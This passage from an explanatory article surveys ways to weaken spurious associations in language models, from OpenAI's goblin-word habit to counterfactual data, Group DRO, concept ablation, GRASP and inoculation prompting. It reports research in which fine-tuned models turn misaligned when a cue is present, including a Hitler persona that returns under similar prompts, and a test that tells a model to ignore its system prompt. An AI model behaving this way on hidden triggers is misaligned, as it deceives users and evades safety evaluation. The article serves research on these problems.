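Some users suggested that the models had picked up programmers' slang. A commenter in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* pointed out that engineers talk about "gremlins in the machine" when a system behaves unpredictably. This is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes occasionally, and such slang is a likely source of the first mentions of goblins. But the slang doesn't explain why those mentions became more common during training.

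### The repairs

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking used creature words less often. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, the share figures imply that mentions fell by about 66%. The other third would remain because the model had also learned to mention goblins without the Nerdy cue.

The company also removed the reward and filtered training data containing creature words. Both steps came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. It used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy excluded. One would expect this if the habit had passed into the training data, though other differences between the models could also have contributed.

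For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction not to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction from the Codex code on 28 April. OpenAI also published a command that removes it.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also tested the Codex prompt on a small scale. The prompt cut GPT-5.2's choice of "goblin" as a favourite word from eight answers in ten to zero. But when the question asked for a creature beginning with "g" and told the model to ignore its system prompt, GPT-5.4's "goblin" answers rose from zero in ten to three. The instruction may have encouraged the word by naming it, although three answers in ten could be chance.

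There seem to be no published counts of creature words for later OpenAI models, so nobody outside the company can tell whether removing the reward and filtering the data worked. A user's report on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.6 dialogue behavior*, describes a different habit. GPT-5.6 keeps making fictional characters pick apart the wording of each other's lines, even when told not to. Futurism reports a similar problem at another developer, Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos kept bringing up the cultural theorist Mark Fisher in separate conversations about philosophy.

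## Methods for weakening an association, and their costs

The right remedy for an unwanted output depends on its cause. Deleting a distracting sentence doesn't help if the model never learned the fact, and teaching the fact again may not help if the sentence overrides it.

### Finding the cause

Take the prompt "Honda Civic, produced by Honda. The original language of A Secret was", which Llama-3 completed with "Japanese" instead of "French". Four changes narrow down the cause:

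1. Remove the cue, leaving only the sentence about *A Secret*.
2. Replace it with something similar in meaning, such as "Toyota Corolla, produced by Toyota."
3. Replace it with a random word, such as "Promotion".
4. Reword the question, with and without the cue.

A single answer could be due to chance, so it is better to compare probabilities or run each version many times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Japanese" has a probability of 40% after Honda, 35% after Toyota, 3% after "Promotion" and 2% with nothing in front. The strength of the Honda cue is then ln(40/2), or about 3, and the Toyota cue is nearly as strong.

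| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| "Japanese" goes away without Honda and comes back with Toyota | A learned link from Japanese companies to the language |
| The model writes "Honda", or "Promotion" when that word takes its place | Copying from the prompt |
| The error depends on how the question is worded, even without the cue | Grammatical form, or a weak link from that wording to the fact |
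| No version produces "French" | A missing fact |

None of these results is proof. The Toyota sentence has the same grammar as the Honda one, so a further test should use a Fiat to see whether the answer becomes "Italian". Rewording changes the vocabulary along with the grammar, and a fact the model fails to produce in four wordings may appear in a fifth. Several causes can also act together. The procedure shows what a cue does in one prompt but not how the model learned the association. Finding that out requires changing the training data and training again, as Murray and colleagues did with Tülu 3.

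### Counterfactual examples

If a cue predicts the label in the training data, a developer can add examples where it doesn't. *SALAD* (2025) describes such counterfactual data as a way to disrupt false correlations between words and labels. In the film-review example, the developer could copy every review, delete the director's name from the copies that contain it, add it to the others, and keep the labels. The name would then occur in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so it would no longer help predict the label.

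Adding ordinary good examples is less effective, because the cue still occurs only with the bad output. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When that question was changed to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

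Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, treat this as a spurious correlation and use counterfactual examples to break it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice and added 1,080 safe examples on general topics. In their method, half of the safe examples are copies of the other half, with a sentence from a random training prompt attached to each request. The sentence describes the user's situation, and the safe answer stays the same. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions that came after a sentence about the training domain:

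| Added to the bad advice | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Safe examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half as many safe examples, each used twice | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| The same, copies with an everyday sentence | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| The same, copies with a sentence from the training prompts | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Ordinary safe examples had already lowered the rate to 1.9–5.6% when the test prompt lacked the extra sentence, so a standard test would have missed most of the problem. The models still gave bad advice in the training domain, as the fine-tuning had taught them to, so the method had not simply prevented learning.

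Creating counterfactual data usually requires knowing the spurious feature in advance. This method requires less knowledge, since even everyday sentences produced about three quarters of the improvement. The developer only has to guess that the cue will describe the user's situation. The method could fail if the cue is in the system prompt or the answer format. Mai and Kaczér also tested only one model.

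Developers also can't rely on checking training examples one at a time. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its context, but the behaviour spread to contexts where it wasn't. On questions about gender equality, the misalignment rate rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% afterwards.

Counterfactual pairs can also correct a reward model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, the answers differ mainly in a quality that matters, and the label marks the better one. In the second, they differ in ways irrelevant to the question, and the label is a tie. Labeling an answer with a goblin and the same answer without it as a tie would train a reward model to ignore goblins, but again, someone would have to notice the goblins first.

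### Varied wording

When the cue is a grammatical pattern, the developer can write the questions in each domain in many ways and use the same patterns across domains, so that the pattern no longer predicts the domain. Varied wording also strengthens weak links to a fact, as it did in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. But Qin and colleagues found that variety can also make a model learn the wrong rule if most examples still fit that rule.

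*Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) applies the idea to models that answer from retrieved documents. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to give the same answer whether it saw the original passage or an altered one. Ordinary fine-tuning worked better on passages like those in training, while direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, worked better on other passages. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* also found no training method that was best on every task, though preference training was relatively robust in mathematics.

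### Group DRO

Instead of adding examples, a developer can give more weight to those that contradict the shortcut. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, divides the training data into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

min_θ max_g *L*_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and *L*_g for its average loss on group *g*. In the film-review example, the groups are the four combinations of label and name:

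| Group | Share of reviews | Errors, name rule | Errors, opinion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with the name | 47.5% | 0% | 5% |
| Negative, without the name | 47.5% | 0% | 5% |
| Positive, without the name | 2.5% | 100% | 5% |
| Negative, with the name | 2.5% | 100% | 5% |

Both rules have an average error of 5%, so ordinary training does not favor the opinion rule. The worst group's error is 100% under the name rule and 5% under the opinion rule, so Group DRO strongly favors the opinion rule.

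*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) derives the worst-group objective from the broader aim of doing well on any mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when the group with the largest loss gets all the weight. Minimizing the largest group loss therefore minimizes the worst loss over all mixtures.

However, the objective uses training loss, which a large network can bring close to zero in every group by memorising the exceptions. The same paper finds that without strong regularisation, meaning limits on how closely they fit the training data, large networks still do badly on new examples from the worst group. Wrong labels are also a problem. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a group with many of them has a high loss that the model can lower only by fitting the errors.

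The developer must also label the groups. Ten yes-or-no features and two labels give 2,048 groups, and nobody can list every cue that might affect open-ended text. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) is one of several attempts to do without group labels.

### Retraining the last layer

A network may learn the right feature and still give too much weight to the spurious one. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes a remedy for such classifiers that takes little compute. The developer retrains only the last layer, using a small dataset with groups of equal size.

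In medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that retraining the last layer can raise accuracy on the worst-performing group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. Retraining also can't help a network that never learned the right feature, such as one that ignored all but the simplest feature. A language model uses its last layer to score every possible next word, so changing that layer to weaken one association could affect many others.

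### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, aims to stop a model from using an unwanted concept while it learns a task. The developer first finds a direction *v* in the model's internal states that represents the concept. During fine-tuning, each state *h* is replaced by

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

where *v* has length 1. This removes the part of the state that lies along *v*, so training can't lower the loss by relying on it. Blocking the directions associated with a misaligned persona, described earlier, works in the same way.

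Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object that the model may need the concept for the task. They propose leaving the concept in place and blocking only new reliance on it. Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once and finds the largest simple pattern in each matrix of weight changes. It then discards that model and fine-tunes the original again, removing the part of each update that lies along the pattern.

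This method did not require anyone to label the concept in advance. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, it removed all the measured misalignment and preserved 98% of the task performance. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold.

The method works only if the largest pattern really is the spurious one. The paper proves that the two match closely when the spurious signal is much stronger than the task's and the task consists of many different skills. With unlimited data, the match is at least

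1 − 2*m* / (*s*√*r*)

where 1 is a perfect match, *m* is the strength of the task signal, *s* that of the spurious signal, and *r* roughly the number of separate skills. If the spurious signal is ten times as strong and there are 25 skills, the match is at least 0.96. If the signals are equally strong and there are four skills, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. A developer who fine-tunes a model on one simple skill might therefore remove the skill. Undoing the largest weight changes, which limited the spread of words such as "vermilion", relies on a similar bet that the largest changes do most of the harm.

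### Inoculation prompting

A stranger method is to ask for the unwanted trait during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary prompts in English, though still often in capitals.

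They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. This fits the update rule given earlier, where the push on a token's logit is proportional to 1 − *p*. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.1% without the instruction and 95% with it, the push falls from 0.999 to 0.05. Stepping-stone rewriting also works by making a word less surprising.

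Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on a spurious correlation. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, all reviews that mentioned ambiance were rated 3 or 4, and all others were rated lower. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance get higher ratings restored most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Naming a different feature, such as food, worked much less well, so the developer again has to know the cue.

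The prompt's wording also matters. In a task where the model learned to agree with users' maths, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence starting with "Respond". Prompts that brought out the unwanted trait before training generally worked better, so developers can use this to choose between prompts.

Inoculation can also suppress the trait the developer wants. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares several methods on one task, measuring how much of the unwanted trait leaks into answers where nobody asked for it and how much of the wanted trait remains:

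| Method | Leakage (0–1): Qwen | Gemma | OLMo | Wanted trait kept: Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.887 | 0.769 | 0.425 | 89.7% | 94.5% | 49.5% |
| Plain inoculation | 0.285 | 0.194 | 0.424 | 19.3% | 14.3% | 25.8% |
| Inoculation adapter | 0.321 | 0.220 | 0.320 | 2.5% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Stratified inoculation | 0.137 | 0.124 | 0.244 | 96.2% | 77.0% | 48.5% |

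Plain inoculation did not reduce leakage in OLMo and removed most of the wanted trait in Qwen and Gemma. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stratified version. It takes a small set of clean examples that show only the wanted trait, typically 5% of the data, and repeats them until they make up a quarter of training. It gives these examples varied ordinary prompts and uses the inoculation prompt only for the rest, which in effect adds counterfactual data. Leakage rises substantially when some of the supposedly clean examples contain the unwanted trait.

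An inoculation adapter is a small set of extra weights that already produces the unwanted trait. The developer attaches it during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed it for traits that a prompt can't bring out, such as writing in a cipher the model doesn't know. *Inoculation Adapters* reports better average trade-offs across nine tests than plain inoculation or CAFT, but with wide uncertainty. The adapter did much worse on a different task, shown in the table, where almost none of the wanted trait remained.

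### When the suppressed behaviour comes back

Asking for a trait during training can turn the request into a new cue for that trait. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that gave it a Hitler persona whenever a prompt asked for a particular answer format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers to such prompts. After training with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did so unless the test prompt contained the same instruction, in which case the rate was close to 100%.

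The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", and the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back at substantial rates, though these varied greatly between training runs. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar prompts undid its effect.

A prompt's similarity to the training prompt seems to matter more than its literal meaning in bringing back suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts recover more of the behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one produced by the inoculation prompt. Comparing internal states predicted the effect better than comparing the texts alone. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which uses an invented word as the cue, prompts that negated the inoculation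 prompt often still produced misaligned behaviour.

Training a model on its own answers can weaken the association. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers it had written itself, and then saw no misalignment with harmless or opposite versions of the inoculation prompt. The exact prompt still produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

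### Changing the prompt

Users can't usually retrain a model, but they can change its prompt. Context filtering removes irrelevant text from the prompt. This works whenever the filter identifies the cue as irrelevant, because a cue that isn't in the prompt can't affect the answer. But relevance is hard to judge. In the experiment on stored facts about users, filtering by similarity prevented many harmful uses of those facts but also many helpful ones.

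Telling the model to ignore irrelevant text often does little. It barely changed the leakage of emotion in small models. Wichers and colleagues told the model trained on restaurant reviews that any rating was possible "regardless of category", but this made only a small difference when the model had been trained without inoculation.

### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding compares two sets of next-token probabilities and favours tokens that are likely in one but not the other. In its original form, the second set comes from a smaller model. To counter a cue, one can instead use the same model with a prompt that isolates the cue:

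score(*y*) = ln P(*y* | whole prompt) − λ ln P(*y* | cue alone)

Here *y* is a candidate token and λ sets the strength of the correction. In the Honda example, the second prompt could be "Honda Civic, produced by Honda. The original language was". With invented probabilities and λ = 1, the scores might be:

| Token | Whole prompt | Cue alone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Japanese" | 50% | 60% | −0.18 |
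| "French" | 30% | 5% | 1.79 |
| "banana" | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 4.61 |

"French" now ranks above "Japanese", but "banana" ranks above both because it is even less likely in the second set. The usual safeguard is to consider only tokens that are reasonably likely given the whole prompt, for example those with at least a tenth of the top token's probability.

This method is mainly useful when the cue can't simply be deleted because the question depends on it. In the Schrödinger's cat example, subtracting the predictions for the same prompt without the word "dead" would strengthen that word's influence. The method requires a second calculation for every token, and it penalises an answer that the cue supports even when that answer is right.

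### Does "don't mention it" backfire?

An instruction not to use a word also puts the word in the prompt. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested such instructions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 2,500 prompts that have an obvious one-word answer, such as naming the capital of France. The model answered each prompt with and without an instruction not to use that answer.

Telling the model not to use a word usually helped, but it failed more often when the word had been likely to begin with. The forbidden word still appeared in 44% of answers when its original probability was at least 80%, compared with 5% when it was below 20%. But many of the words below 20% were unlikely to appear anyway. For that group, the instruction slightly lowered the word's probability on most prompts and raised it a lot on a few, so the average hardly changed.

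Telling the model not to use a word raised that word's probability in about 16% of prompts. The rate was 27% among prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the rule and 13% among the rest. Naming a word can therefore make it more likely, but most failures occurred because the instruction lowered the word's probability too little or hardly changed it.

Rana compared cases where a model used a word it had been told not to use with cases where it obeyed. The two differed more clearly in the last layers than in how much attention the forbidden word received. In the last layers of failures, feed-forward layers pushed harder towards the word and attention pushed against it less. The word got more attention than "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so overlooking the negation can't explain the difference. Rana tested only one model, with one-word answers.

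Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a stronger rebound across a range of open models, but their main measure compares the word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after a long stretch of other text. The word could be more likely soon after the instruction just because the prompt has recently mentioned it, so the comparison doesn't show that the word became more likely than it would have been without the instruction.

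*Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) reports that banning phrases made them more common during the development of a physics teaching program, though this is one team's experience and not a controlled test. Rana suggests naming a category, such as cities, instead of the forbidden word, but did not test this. If a word must never appear, checking the finished answer for it is safer than any instruction.

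### Checking for damage

Language models also rely on the associations and copying behind these errors to do useful work. A model needs a strong association between Australia and Canberra to recall the capital, and it needs to copy from the prompt to use a name or label it has just read. Switching off copying heads does the most harm on tasks with invented labels. LASER lowered maths scores when the prompt contained the usual eight worked examples.

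A method can also look successful because it stops the model from learning. Riché and colleagues note that setting the learning rate to zero prevents emergent misalignment completely. Every test of a method should therefore measure the wanted skill as well as the unwanted output.

The evaluation should also include factual questions without the cue, tasks that depend on examples in the prompt, and prompts where the cue is relevant, since a model that no longer connects yellow with school buses has lost a true association. After fine-tuning, the developer should add prompts that resemble the training data, including ones with the opposite meaning, because suppressed behaviour tends to return on such prompts.

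| Method | Where it acts | Best evidence | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual examples | Training data | Cued misalignment fell from 18.9–58.2% to 2.6–12.8% | Someone must anticipate the kind of cue |
| Varied wording | Training data | Recall of invented biographies rose from 9.7% to 96.6% | Can reinforce a wrong rule that most examples fit |
| Group DRO | Training objective | Low training loss in the worst group | Needs group labels and strong regularisation |
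| Last-layer retraining | Final weights | Can improve accuracy on the worst group | Some reliance on the cue remains |
| Concept ablation | Internal states during fine-tuning | Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0% | May remove information the task needs |
| GRASP | Weight updates | No measured misalignment after insecure code, 98% of the skill kept | May remove the skill if the task is simple |
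| Inoculation prompting | Training prompts | Leakage in Qwen fell from 0.887 to 0.285 | Wanted trait fell from 89.7% to 19.3%; similar prompts revive the unwanted one |
| Context filtering | Prompt | Harmful use of stored facts fell from 56.2% to 24.4% | Missed helpful facts rose from 23.3% to 71.3% |
| "Ignore irrelevant text" | Prompt | Little or no change in small models | Gives false confidence |
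| Contrastive decoding | Token scores | Invented example only | Extra computation; penalises right answers that the cue supports |
| "Do not use this word" | Prompt | Very likely words still appeared in 44% of answers, down from at least 80% | Raised the word's probability in about 16% of prompts |
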